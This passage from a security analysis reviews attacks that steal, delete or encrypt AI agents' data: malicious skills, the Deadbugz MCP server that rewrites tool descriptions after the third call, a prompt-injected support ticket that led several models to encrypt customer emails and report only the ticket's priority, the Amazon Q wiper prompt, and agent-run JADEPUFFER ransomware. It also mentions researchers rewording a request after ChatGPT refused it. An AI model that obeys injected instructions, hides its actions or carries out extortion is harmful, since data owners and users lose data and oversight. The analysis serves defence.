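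The tests in containers had the same gap. A skill went to the reviewers if it sent the bait to an outside address, made unexplained network connections, unpacked hidden code or tried to gain administrator rights. A skill that only emptied a folder would have shown none of these signs, even though the containers recorded file activity.

The number of destructive skills among the 157 is therefore unknown, but there are hints that some deleted data. Liu and colleagues found undocumented behaviour in 115 of the skills, and about a sixth of that behaviour fell into a catch-all category that includes silent changes to files. One skill specialised in removing traces, which presumably means deleting logs. Another used hooks (commands that the agent runs automatically at set moments) to dump the agent's memory at the end of each session. This seems to mean copying the memory out, since the skill's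 other hooks sent data to outside servers.

A recheck of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates found that 1.9%, about eight, were real attacks that took several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the survey's count leaves out about 80 attacks. A single operator published 85 of the 157 skills, impersonating a different brand with each, and 83 of those both harvested credentials and ran remote code. At most 24 of the other 72 skills (33%) collected credentials, so credential theft dominates the survey partly because of this one operator.

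### What other surveys counted

*MalSkillBench*, whose scanner tests appear above, also classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill catalogue, and labelled 609 of them as malware delivery. Typically, such a skill lists an extra component as a requirement, and that component is the malware. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, and 247 were aimed at cryptocurrency wallets and similar targets.

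Its list of behaviours includes ransomware but gives no count for it. The behaviours with published counts add up to 694 skills, so if each skill has one label, at most nine of the 703 were ransomware. The list has no category for plain deletion. The researchers checked the list against the skills they had collected and concluded that it missed no common behaviour, which is some evidence that openly destructive skills were rare.

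A third survey, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), scanned 134,934 skills from three catalogues and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 hid their purpose behind an ordinary function, and the researchers sorted them by main goal. Thirty-five were for credential theft and 34 were malicious installers. The other 13 disabled safety controls, spied on conversations, connected the agent to an attacker's server or planted hidden instructions. None had destruction as its main goal, but each skill was assigned only one goal, so a skill that stole credentials and also deleted files would be counted only under credential theft. The detector also read only the main instruction file, not the separate scripts, where deletion code would more naturally go.

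The share of skills that are malicious varies widely between catalogues and dates. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a March 2026 Cisco estimate that one campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the catalogue. Two other surveys put the share at 0.1% to 0.2%. The reported harms vary much less. *SKILLLITE* also lists theft, malware delivery and remote access.

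All of these studies examine whether a skill's author meant harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that this overlooks how much authority a skill has, because even a well-meant skill can be dangerous if it has too much. None of the counts would include a badly written clean-up skill that erased a memory folder by accident.

### Deadbugz

Liu and colleagues left out MCP servers, but *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), reported in August 2026, describes a campaign that used one. The security company Pillar Security found the campaign on GitHub. The malicious server offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it, and at first they did only that.

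The server counted each client's calls and, after the third, changed the tool descriptions and prompts it supplied. The new text contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the user's command history and the settings of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. It also included an instruction to hide this from the user. MCP allows a server to announce that its tools have changed, so a compatible client could pick up the new text without reinstallation.

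The server was remote in most of the proposed installations, so the theft depended on the agent obeying the injected text and using another tool to search the user's files. Pillar itself triggered the change by sending harmless requests, and it reports no theft from an actual user.

The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. One account sent 23 of them to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's settings, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's own machine, and two were directory listings. When Pillar checked, maintainers had closed 19 and merged none.

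A maintainer who connected the server, tried each tool once and read the descriptions would have found nothing wrong, because such a review shows only how a tool behaves at the time. Reading the published source code would have revealed the trigger, but outsiders cannot be sure that a remote server runs the code its owner has published. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 98 sources on attacks against agents, found the same kind of delay in 31 of the 34 attacks on memory and document retrieval, which took effect only when the agent later recalled the planted material.

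Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint of each tool's definition when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if the definition changes. That would have caught Deadbugz, but not a tool that keeps the same description and changes only what its code does. A destructive tool like those Hu and colleagues built can work without changing its description. The counterfeit MCP package postmark-mcp, an earlier case that Fogel mentions, may have been of this type. It gained users first, and a later update made it secretly copy their outgoing email.

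The reported aim of Deadbugz was theft. The delay would matter more if the aim were deletion, because revoking keys afterwards would not limit the damage.

### Ransomware delivered through a skill

Anthropic introduced skills for Claude in October 2025. By the end of that month, the security company Cato Networks had used one to run ransomware and had told Anthropic. Cherny (2025), in *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, explains that Cato took Anthropic's open-source skill for making animated images and added a small function that looked like a finishing step. The function downloaded and ran a program. In the test, this program was MedusaLocker, an existing strain of ransomware, and it encrypted the files in the test environment. The user had approved the skill once and saw no further warning.

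Claude checked the skill before running it but could see only the code in the skill, not the code that the skill fetched afterwards, according to Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025).

Anthropic replied that skills are meant to run code, that users see a warning first, and that users are responsible for running only skills they trust. Cherny accepts that skills are meant to run code but objects to how much a single approval covers. This is a good objection because a user cannot judge a program that the skill has not yet downloaded.

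This was a demonstration in a controlled environment, with no victims. Cherny does not single out memory files or credentials among the encrypted files. On a real machine, any ransomware running under the user's account could encrypt them if it targeted those file types. Liu and colleagues list Cato's test among "real-world incidents" in one place, but elsewhere correctly say that Cato demonstrated the attack.

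The demonstration also shows how the surveys could miss destructive payloads. Cato's skill contained no encryption code, only code to fetch and run something else. Liu and colleagues would have counted it among the 118 skills that run outside code, and *MalSkillBench* would probably have classified it as malware delivery. Any skill in those groups could fetch a destructive payload, and an attacker can replace the payload after researchers have examined it. Still, what researchers know about the payloads points mostly to theft.

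### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a programming assistant with an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an intruder got destructive instructions into an official release of the extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build system held a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it needed. The intruder used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included the code in version 1.84.0.

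AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the addition was a prompt injection telling the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources, including stored data, virtual machines and user accounts. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the release to 17 July and reports more than 964,000 total installations of the extension. That figure covers every version, so it doesn't show how many people received this one.

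AWS reported that nobody lost data. Its investigators found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that customers' environments were unchanged. AWS withdrew the version and released a corrected one. Because the code never ran, the incident does not show whether the model would have followed the instructions.

Unlike Cato's test, this was an intrusion into a real product that reached users. The motive is less certain. The prompt was reportedly a warning about Amazon's security, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, but AWS's bulletin neither confirms nor denies this.

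The reported instructions did not mention agent memory or a knowledge base, though either could have been among the local files. Deleting cloud user accounts would have been closer to an attack on credentials. An agent that logs in through a deleted account loses its access, and a saved copy of the old key would not restore it.

### Worms that erase home folders

In November 2025 a second version of Shai-Hulud, a self-copying malicious program, or worm, spread through npm, the main catalogue of JavaScript packages. It ran when someone installed an infected package. Datadog Security Labs found that it collected credentials, published them in a public GitHub repository and used the victim's npm login to infect up to 100 of the victim's packages.

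If the worm could neither steal nor spread, it tried to delete every writable file that the user owned in the home folder. According to Koi Security, four conditions all had to hold first: the worm could not log in to GitHub, create a repository there, obtain a GitHub token or find an npm token. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, adds that the worm overwrote the files as it deleted them, which would prevent ordinary recovery software from restoring them.

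This was a real, large-scale attack, but the amount of data lost is unclear. SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* gives the number of packages in its title, and The Hacker News (2025) cites a count by the security company Wiz of over 25,000 affected repositories belonging to about 350 users. Neither figure measures erased computers. The repositories Wiz counted were probably affected through computers that were not erased, because the worm needed a working GitHub login to affect a repository and did not start deleting files when it had one. A machine where it found nothing to steal would have lost its files without adding to Wiz's total.

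Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw all keep their memory in the home folder by default. On a machine where the worm's deletion ran, it would have erased the agent's notes and locally stored logins along with the user's own files, even though the worm did not target agents' data for deletion. It would also have erased any copy of the memory elsewhere in the home folder.

Akamai reports that Mini Shai-Hulud, a related worm active in 2026, leaves a background program running with a stolen token, and that this program wipes the home folder as soon as someone revokes the token. Revoking a stolen credential is normally the right first response, but here it destroys the victim's files unless someone has already stopped the program or disconnected the machine.

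The same worm adds itself to Claude Code's session hooks to survive on the machine. Its deletion covers the whole home folder and does not single out the agent's memory.

### Why theft turns up more often than destruction

One possible explanation is that attackers gain more from theft than from deletion or encryption. A stolen key can open other systems, and stolen cryptocurrency can be spent. Deletion brings in no money. An attacker who encrypts data for ransom has to contact the victim, negotiate and hope that there is no backup, and an individual may not pay much for an agent's notes. Destroying data also draws attention to the tool and can end the attacker's access to the machine.

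The two worms fit this explanation well because both were designed to put theft first. The second Shai-Hulud deleted files only where it found nothing to steal or use to spread. Mini Shai-Hulud used the threat of deletion to protect a stolen token.

Technical difficulty explains very little about how often these tools appear in circulation. *MalSkillBench* studied circulating skills and also used a language model to write new ones. All 146 of the new ransomware skills that put the harmful act in code worked when an agent ran them. That was the highest success rate among the nine behaviours tested in that form. Hu and colleagues' encryption tools were similarly easy to produce.

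The other explanation is that investigators look for theft. Liu and colleagues put fake keys in their containers and monitored whether the keys were sent out, but their criteria did not cover deleted files. Hu and colleagues' tests showed that scanners are also poor at recognising deletion. Research on defences rarely covers repair or recovery either. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repair damaged data or software and two concern recovery after an incident.

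Snapshots of a catalogue also overrepresent malicious skills that survive longer, because the number present on a given day is roughly the number uploaded per day multiplied by the days each one survives. Suppose attackers upload equal numbers of thieving and destructive skills, and a thieving skill lasts 90 days before anyone reports it while a destructive one lasts three. A snapshot would then contain 30 thieving skills for every destructive one. These figures are hypothetical, but Liu and colleagues describe a period of about three months in which malicious skills went undetected.

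*MalSkillBench* is less exposed to this bias because it also recovered skills that catalogues had already removed. Its search started from public reports, and a skill that encrypted people's files for ransom would probably be reported, since the attacker has to tell the victim about the attack to demand money. Even so, the search found at most nine ransomware skills.

Ransomware is probably rare among skills, and incentives are the better explanation for its scarcity. That could change if attackers find owners who will pay, and the JADEPUFFER attacks of July 2026 included ransomware aimed at AI files. No one can reliably say how common selective deletion is, because a user whose agent has lost a few database records may blame a software fault or never notice, and none of the surveys would have recorded the loss.

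Researchers could test fairly easily whether the malicious skills delete or encrypt an agent's memory and knowledge bases. Liu and colleagues published their testing system and offer the malicious samples to vetted researchers. Someone could add a decoy memory folder, a small knowledge base and a database of notes to the system's containers, run the skills again and compare the contents before and after.

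## Encrypting database records through a legitimate tool: Trend Micro's demonstration

An attacker can also get data encrypted without supplying a tool or a skill, if an agent reads the attacker's text and already has a legitimate tool that can change the data. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, TrendAI (part of the security company Trend Micro) demonstrates this on a customer database, under the heading "Database ransomware without malware".

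### The test system

The researchers built an agent that sorted support tickets. A scheduled task started it at regular intervals, and it read the newest ticket and assigned a priority, with no person checking its work. The agent ran in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent, and an MCP server connected it to a PostgreSQL database.

The agent's database account had write access by design, but it could do two things that sorting tickets does not require. It could update the customer table and switch on pgcrypto, an optional encryption extension that many installations leave off. According to PostgreSQL's *pgcrypto*, an account without administrator rights can install the extension if it has the CREATE privilege, which lets it add new structures to the database.

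The attack began with a prompt injection in the description field of a ticket sent through the public support form. The agent followed the injected instructions, enabled the extension and replaced every address in the customers' email column with ciphertext, using a passphrase the attacker had chosen. It then assigned the ticket a priority and reported only that, partly because the researchers' standing instructions told it not to explain its database operations.

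The researchers chose the email column because customers use their addresses to log in and reset passwords. Encrypting it with a single command broke both functions and stopped outgoing notices. The attacker needed no stolen password, and the audit logs would attribute the change to the agent's own account. The test involved no real customers or ransom demand.

The researchers wrote seven versions of the ticket before one worked reliably. They had help from ChatGPT, which refused at first but complied after they reworded the request. They tested each version on the agent and corrected what failed. An outside attacker would have to test on a copy of the victim's agent or send failed attempts to a support queue where staff might notice them.

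The attack worked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It also worked when the researchers replaced OpenCode with Claude Code or with a custom agent built on OpenAI's software kit. TrendAI gives no success rates or number of attempts, so the attack may have worked on a given model every time or only once. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released newer ones by 27 May 2026, the date Trend Micro's *Cybercrime & Digital Threats* gives for the first part of the series.

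### Getting the addresses back

TrendAI suggests that a victim might recover the data by finding the passphrase in PostgreSQL's write-ahead log (WAL), a running record of changes that the database uses to repair itself after a crash. It wrongly claims that the log contains the executed commands word for word. The log stores the changes to the rows, in this case the ciphertext. Rouhaud (2023), in *Extracting SQL from WAL?*, explains that the records contain nothing about the queries that produced them, and van de Meent (2023) gave the same answer on the PostgreSQL developers' mailing list.

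The WAL might still contain the passphrase, because the ticket was itself a database record and the WAL stores the contents of newly inserted records. Rouhaud used this to recover inserted rows for a customer who had lost one copy of a database, although he also needed a surviving copy to interpret the WAL. A specialist with the WAL from the time the ticket arrived might be able to read the original ticket, even if the attacker had since edited it. The passphrase could also be in the agent's record of its tool calls. It is less likely to be in the database server's ordinary log, because the server does not log the text of commands by default, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings.

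These copies of the decryption passphrase exist only because the same passphrase encrypts the records. Hybrid encryption would have left behind only a public key, which cannot decrypt them, so owners should not count on finding a usable key.

The WAL is more useful for restoring the data directly. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, an owner can combine a base backup (a full copy of the database files) with archived WAL to return the database to any moment since that backup. The owner could restore it to just before the encryption without the passphrase. The same method works after a deletion.

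Whether the owner can do this depends largely on settings made before the attack. TrendAI notes that Amazon's and Google's managed PostgreSQL services typically archive the log and keep it for several days. On a self-hosted server, archiving is off by default, and a busy database may overwrite the log within minutes or hours. The owner would then have to restore the last ordinary backup and lose any changes made since. TrendAI does not report trying any form of recovery.

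### How this differs from a malicious tool

A table may look the same whether a legitimate or a malicious tool encrypted it, but the two attacks require different defences.

| Question | Prompt injection through an honest tool | Malicious tool code |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the harmful instruction? | In text that the agent reads, here a support ticket | In the tool's own code |
| Can the model refuse? | Yes, but not reliably | Only by not calling the tool |
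| What does a code scanner see? | An ordinary database tool | Code that deletes or encrypts, which scanners often miss |
| Which permission would have prevented the loss? | A database account that can change only a ticket's priority | A restricted account or sandbox that keeps the tool away from the data |

The database tool in the demonstration correctly accepted a command, ran it and returned the result. Even a perfect scanner would have approved the tool, because the harmful command did not exist until the model wrote it. The tool's code also matched its description, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

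However, the model had to write every harmful command itself, so it could have refused any of them. A model that calls a malicious tool can't do this, because it doesn't see the tool's code. Better training can therefore make injected instructions less likely to succeed, but it does little against a tool whose description looks harmless.

Some attacks fall between these two types. CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) covers attacks that use a tool's description and other metadata to influence the model. The harmful instruction comes with the tool, as it did in the Deadbugz campaign, but the model can still refuse it. A scanner that reads descriptions as well as code can find the instruction.

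Another test in TrendAI's report used a legitimate but faulty tool, a PostgreSQL MCP server that was advertised as read-only but had a flaw that allowed changes. People had downloaded it more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a catalogue of ready-to-run software. In the test, an injected ticket led the agent to copy login tokens and API keys into a comment that the attacker could read. Reading the source code could have exposed the flaw and prevented this. Datadog had published the flaw in August 2025, but the faulty version stayed available until early 2026, when TrendAI reported it to Docker.

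The permissions that would have prevented the loss are also set in different places in the two cases. Supabase's *Column Level Security* explains that PostgreSQL can grant rights on a single column, so an owner could let the ticket agent change priorities and nothing else. Even if the agent followed the injected instructions, it could not then alter a customer's address. MalTool's database deletion tools worked on SQLite, which has no user accounts, so only the operating system's limits on access to the file would apply.

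### Is the architecture or the model at fault?

TrendAI describes the underlying problem as "architectural rather than model-level". In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park uses the term return-to-tool for attacks in which an injected instruction makes an agent use its authorised tools against whoever it serves. The report concedes that newer models may refuse particular wordings, but argues that an attacker can keep looking for one that works as long as the agent reads outside text and has access to valuable data.

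A simple calculation shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. If a model obeys a malicious ticket with probability p, and each of n tickets is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Park considers a model that refuses nine times out of ten. At that rate, seven tickets give the attacker a 52% chance of success. If the model refused 999 times out of 1,000, the attacker would need 693 tickets for an even chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones. Hundreds of strange tickets would also be hard to overlook. A better model does not remove the risk, but it can make an easy attack slow and conspicuous.

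The attack succeeded with six models from three companies, so the weakness was not limited to one model or company. Without success rates, however, the published results cannot show how much the choice of model matters, or whether newer models resisted more often than older ones.

In TrendAI's third test, the researchers tried 200 injected texts on each of 13 models, 2,600 runs in all, to make an agent that processes passports leak other customers' records. TrendAI plots the outcomes on a chart and states that most major vendors had at least one model that leaked something in response to at least one text. A single partial leak in 200 attempts would meet that description. "Most" implies that at least one vendor's models resisted every text, in which case the choice of model made a large difference.

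The disagreement is partly about what counts as architecture. Current language models receive their instructions and the text they are working on as one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart, though training can improve this. The agent could also alter records that the ticket's author could not. The people who set up the account chose to give the agent this access, and they could have changed it without changing the model.

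TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* lists model upgrades and standard role-based access control (permissions assigned according to an account's job) among the measures that do not work, on the grounds that the agent had permission to update the email column. It then recommends a separate writing agent whose account can change only a ticket's priority, which is role-based access control with a narrower role. The original role gave the agent more access than the job required, and a narrower one would have protected the email addresses even with the same model and the same ticket.

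Other security specialists give similar advice without ruling out a role for the model. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch, 2025), a presentation from the AI security team of the chip company NVIDIA, advises developers to assume that attackers can control the model and to be careful about which tools it can use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that architecture can do much to contain or amplify such attacks, but that model developers, deployers and users share responsibility for security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not appear to have published replies to TrendAI.

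TrendAI is right that owners should not rely on the model to protect the data, but its claim is too strong if it means that the model hardly matters. The model affects how often an injected instruction succeeds, and permissions limit the damage when one does.

### When the records are the agent's own memory

The narrow role works for a ticket agent because the agent needs to write only one small number. An agent that keeps a memory has to write free text and revise it later. If its notes are in a database, an account that can write and revise them can usually also replace every note with ciphertext.

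Some of TrendAI's other recommendations are weaker for the same reason. TrendAI proposes that one agent read the tickets and another write to the database, with only a ticket number and a priority passing between them. This format would block harmful commands, but also useful notes, such as one saying that a customer prefers phone calls. A format that allowed such notes could also carry false ones, or a prompt injection that takes effect when the agent next reads its memory.

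Removing the right to install extensions still wouldn't hinder the agent, which doesn't need pgcrypto to keep notes. It would have blocked the method used in the demonstration, but an account that can rewrite a note can also replace it with a blank. The attacker would then have no key to sell, but the owner would be no better off. Database roles that forbid deletion don't prevent this either if they allow overwriting existing records.

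Limits on the size of a change are more promising. TrendAI recommends holding bulk changes until a person has seen the actual command and the number of rows it affects. An agent normally adds or revises a few notes at a time, so a command that rewrites all of them would stand out, even though the account has permission to change each one. Requiring approval for every memory update would be less useful, because people would soon approve updates without reading them. A limit on bulk changes would not prevent the loss of one important note, such as an instruction never to contact a certain customer.

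An agent's knowledge base and credentials are easier to protect from this attack than its memory. The agent mostly reads them, so its account often doesn't need permission to change them. Read access still allows theft, as the test with the faulty MCP server showed.

Damage to memory may also take longer to notice, because an agent that cannot read its notes may carry on without them, whereas customers who cannot log in will complain. TrendAI suggests planting fake records that raise an alarm whenever an agent touches them, because it assumes no legitimate task would involve them. That assumption fails when an agent searches its whole memory, since an ordinary search could bring up a fake record. An alarm that goes off only when someone changes the fake record would suit memory better.

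## The JADEPUFFER attacks: a lost key and ransomware aimed at AI files

TrendAI encrypted records in its own test database. In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported two attacks by an operator it calls JADEPUFFER, who tried to do this for money, apparently with an AI agent carrying out the work. The attacker got in through an unpatched server running Langflow, an open-source framework for building agents. A flaw let anyone on the internet run code on the server without logging in. According to The Hacker News (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as actively exploited since May 2025. Neither attack involved a malicious tool, a skill or an injected support ticket.

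What the attacker did to the data matters more to an agent's owner than how the attacker got in. In the first attack, the operator encrypted a set of configuration records with a key that apparently nobody kept. In the second, the operator brought ENCFORGE, a ransomware program whose target list includes AI models, vector indexes and training data.

### 1,342 records and their history

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes the first attack. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig. CyberScoop interviewed him for *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, which dates the attack to late June. The attacker moved from the Langflow server to a second machine, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, an Alibaba service that stores the settings other programs read. Nacos kept those settings in the database, where the attacker had full administrator rights.

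The attacker's code generated a random key and copied 1,342 configuration records into a new table, encrypting their contents with a built-in MySQL function. It then deleted the original table and the table that held the records' earlier versions, and left a ransom note in a separate table.

An administrator would normally use that history to undo a bad change. It gave no protection here because it was stored in the same database as the records, where the same account could delete it. The code made no encrypted copy of the history, so even the right key would have recovered only the current settings.

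The attacker then deleted whole databases, including some that held customer and user data. One deletion failed because of a rule that protects links between tables. The next command suspended the rule, repeated the deletion and switched the rule back on. The attacker claimed in the ransom note to have encrypted customer data and personal information as well as the settings, but the code Sysdig published encrypts only the settings. If the attacker deleted the customer databases without encrypting them first, no key could restore them.

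### Where the key went

According to Clark, the code displayed the key once as output and never stored it or sent it anywhere. Unlike ordinary ransomware, it also left no encrypted copy of the key for the attacker. The attacker therefore probably didn't have the key that the ransom note offered to sell, so the attack in effect deleted the data, and a victim who paid would have lost the money too.

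Nobody could recover the key by guessing. The attacker claimed to have used 256-bit encryption. MySQL uses a 128-bit key by default, but even that has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. In MySQL's default mode, identical 16-byte blocks of text produce identical blocks of ciphertext. An owner who had an exact copy of one record could therefore recognise its blocks wherever they recurred in the others, but this would recover fragments at best.

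The key may have survived in two other places, the operator's logs and the victim's. The agent corrected failures within seconds, so it evidently read the output of its commands, and the key probably appeared in the text the model received. If the operator's software logged the session, the log could contain the key. Clark's conclusion that payment could not have helped is a sound reading of the code, but nobody outside the operation knows what the operator logged. The key was also part of the command that MySQL ran, so a server set to record the full text of commands would have kept a copy. A victim could easily check the server's logs, but would be unwise to pay in the hope that the attacker had kept a log too.

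The payment details were also unreliable. The Bitcoin address in the note appears as an example in developers' documentation. It is also a working wallet, which had received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions and had immediately passed on every deposit. Clark suggests that either the model reproduced the address from its training data, in which case a stranger would receive any ransom, or the operator controls the wallet.

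The operator may have lost the key by mistake. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who compares the lost key to an amateur's work. Walton adds that the operator didn't provide a Bitcoin address, which is true only if the address in the note belonged to someone else. The second attack supports his view of the key, because the operator returned within weeks with a program designed to preserve its key. An operator who only wanted to destroy data would have had no reason to make that change.

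### What Sysdig recorded and what it inferred

Sysdig captured the attacker's commands on the Langflow server. It did not report examining the database server, so it knows about the damage there mainly from the code meant to cause it.

| Claim about the first attack | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker encrypted 1,342 records and dropped the original and history tables | Captured code, and a later command that added the exact count to the ransom note | Strong, though indirect |
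| The code did not keep the key | The same code | Strong for the code; the operator's own logs are unknown |
| A language model did the technical work | The style of the code, the speed of corrections and a response to planted text | Probable |
| The attacker copied data out before deleting it | A comment in the attacker's code | Unverified |
| The database password came from an earlier break-in | Sysdig did not see the agent find it | Plausible |

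Clark gives four reasons for thinking that a language model ran the attack. Comments throughout the code explained each step and which databases were most valuable, and people rarely annotate throwaway commands. Within 31 seconds of one failed login, the agent issued a 15-line correction that addressed the cause. It also reacted to text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text, although Clark doesn't disclose the text or the reaction. The fourth reason is the Bitcoin address, but it adds little because he calls that question unresolved.

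The comments show that a model wrote the code, but not that the model decided when to run it. The speed of the corrections is better evidence that it did, especially as similar corrections recurred in a session of more than 600 separate pieces of code. A person could have supervised the agent at that pace but could hardly have written the corrections.

Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and directed the operation. Walton objects that many later reports overlooked this person's role. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, finds no contradiction with Sysdig's original claim. That is fair if "end-to-end" refers only to the technical steps, but Clark's first report suggested a broader meaning. The division of labour might also explain the lost key, because a person who gives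 an agent a goal and leaves it to write the code may not notice that the code discards the key the victim would be paying for.

The evidence of data theft is much weaker. Before the deletions, a comment in the code described the databases as already backed up to a particular server. Clark warns in his report that this is the agent's assertion and that there is no evidence of a transfer to that address. In the interview, however, he referred to "the staging server used for the stolen data", as if the theft were established. The report is safer to rely on. A victim would have to treat the customer data as disclosed without counting on the attacker to have a copy to return.

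### The file types that ENCFORGE looks for

Sysdig published its account of the second attack, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), on 20 July. It reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow server and tried to run ENCFORGE on its host machine. ENCFORGE searches the whole disk for about 180 file types and encrypts the files it finds. It first closes any program that has a target file open, so an agent using its database at the time would lose access to it before the file was encrypted. Sysdig checked two forms of the program, and antivirus services recognised neither.

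Clark names 27 of the file types, about 15% of the total. The table compares them with the formats agents commonly use to store their data.

| Data | Types that Clark names | Common types that he does not name |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | None used mainly for this | Markdown, JSON, SQLite |
| Knowledge base | FAISS vector indexes, word vectors, DuckDB databases, Apple Pages and Numbers documents | Markdown, JSON, SQLite |
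| Credential store | macOS keychains | .env and JSON files |
| Models and training data | PyTorch, TensorFlow, SafeTensors, GGUF, Parquet and others | |

Markdown, JSON, SQLite and .env files could still be among the other 150 or so file types. Ransomware authors have good reason to include ordinary documents and databases, and the list of programs that ENCFORGE closes on Windows includes a SQLite program, which suggests that SQLite files are targets. The operator can also add file types before each run. Markdown's absence from the published names therefore doesn't mean that an agent's Markdown notes are safe.

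Some of the named file types matter more to an agent than others. FAISS is a widely used library for vector indexes, and the owner can rebuild a lost index if the documents survive. Pickle files, which Clark lists among the model formats, can hold any kind of Python data, and some programs use them to store the text of the passages next to the index. Losing both the index and the text could mean losing the knowledge base. A keychain file may contain an agent's login, but ENCFORGE's keychain entries would have done little in this attack because keychains are a macOS feature and the recovered build was for Linux. Clark found no macOS-specific code in it.

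Clark also claims the list covers vector databases and indexes "in nearly every current format". FAISS is the only vector index among the published examples, so they don't support such a broad claim. Many other systems store vectors in general-purpose databases, and whether ENCFORGE would encrypt those depends on the unpublished part of the list.

His argument that the author deliberately targeted AI is stronger. The program's help text gives two kinds of AI model file as examples of types an operator might want to add, and an ordinary ransomware author would be unlikely to think of either. But he goes too far when he denies that this is a general-purpose program adapted for AI. On Windows it would also close Word, Outlook and OneNote, which hold no model files, so it looks more like general ransomware whose author knew what files an AI company keeps.

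### A key that the attacker keeps

ENCFORGE uses hybrid encryption, which the first attack lacked, with a new symmetric key for each run and the attacker's public key built into the program. Its operator can therefore offer to sell victims a means of decryption, which the June code did not allow. Nobody outside the operation has tested whether decryption works, and Sysdig could not have tested it without the private key.

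In the ransom note, the attacker threatens to delete the decryption key permanently unless the victim makes contact within seven days, and claims that every victim has a unique key. Each run does have its own symmetric key, but every machine attacked with the same build depends on the same private key. Deleting that private key would mean giving up any payment from the other victims, so the threat is probably a bluff unless the attacker makes a separate build for each victim, though the attacker could still stop replying.

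A victim should also copy the whole disk before wiping the machine. ENCFORGE cannot send anything over the network, so the encrypted copy of the symmetric key must stay on the victim's disk unless the operator collects it some other way. Erasing the disk could destroy that copy, and the victim might then be unable to decrypt the files even if the private key came to light.

To save time, the program encrypts only selected regions of each file. Clark does not report how large the regions are. A model with large parts missing would probably be useless, but a specialist might recover some rows from a damaged dataset. Short text files, such as an agent's daily notes, would be harder to recover because a single encrypted region could cover the whole file.

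The ransom notes have names such as README, which programming agents often open when they start work on a folder. An agent asked to find out what had happened might therefore read the attacker's instructions, including one not to use recovery tools.

ENCFORGE has no means of stealing data. Clark found no networking code in it, and no sign of a website where the operator might publish victims' files. But Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that, before trying to run ENCFORGE, the attacker extracted cloud keys, database logins and access tokens from the server and used them to enter internal services. An owner who restored every file after such an attack would still have to replace those credentials.

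### Signs that the Langflow server was a decoy

Several details in the two reports suggest that the Langflow server was a honeypot, a machine that security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do, though Clark never calls it one. In the first report, he writes that a stolen credentials file landed "inside the jail", a common term for an isolated environment, where Sysdig logged it as a captured artifact. He also refers to planted text, which someone must have put there for attackers to find.

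The second attack is another clue that the server was a honeypot. Sysdig had already documented a break-in through a well-known flaw, yet the server still had that flaw when the attacker came back. A security company would be expected to warn a real customer to patch it, but would have good reason to leave it unpatched on a honeypot.

If the server was a decoy, the files on it were probably fakes or copies of little value, and the second attack may have harmed nobody. The published evidence doesn't establish that ENCFORGE encrypted any files. The operator's last script counted encrypted files, but Sysdig did not publish the number, and The Hacker News concludes that the evidence shows only a live attempt.

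Clark's account of that attempt also does not explain how ENCFORGE got into the folder from which the agent tried to copy it onto the host. The first download, which should have put it there, had failed. Help Net Security reports that a second attempt succeeded, so Clark may have left out another download. Sysdig analysed a copy from the attacker's own server, which does not show whether there was one.

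The first attack probably caused a real loss. The database was on a separate machine, which Clark describes as a production server, and he removed names that might have identified its owner from the published code. Sysdig also did not see the agent find the database password on the Langflow server, where researchers would probably have left it if they had set up both machines as a trap. The database could still have been another research group's honeypot, but the simpler explanation is that it belonged to a company that had left it exposed.

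On this reading, the two reports describe one probable victim, which lost configuration records and databases. Sysdig does not mention an agent's memory or knowledge base among the losses. The attack aimed at AI files has no known victim.

### Later sightings and disputes

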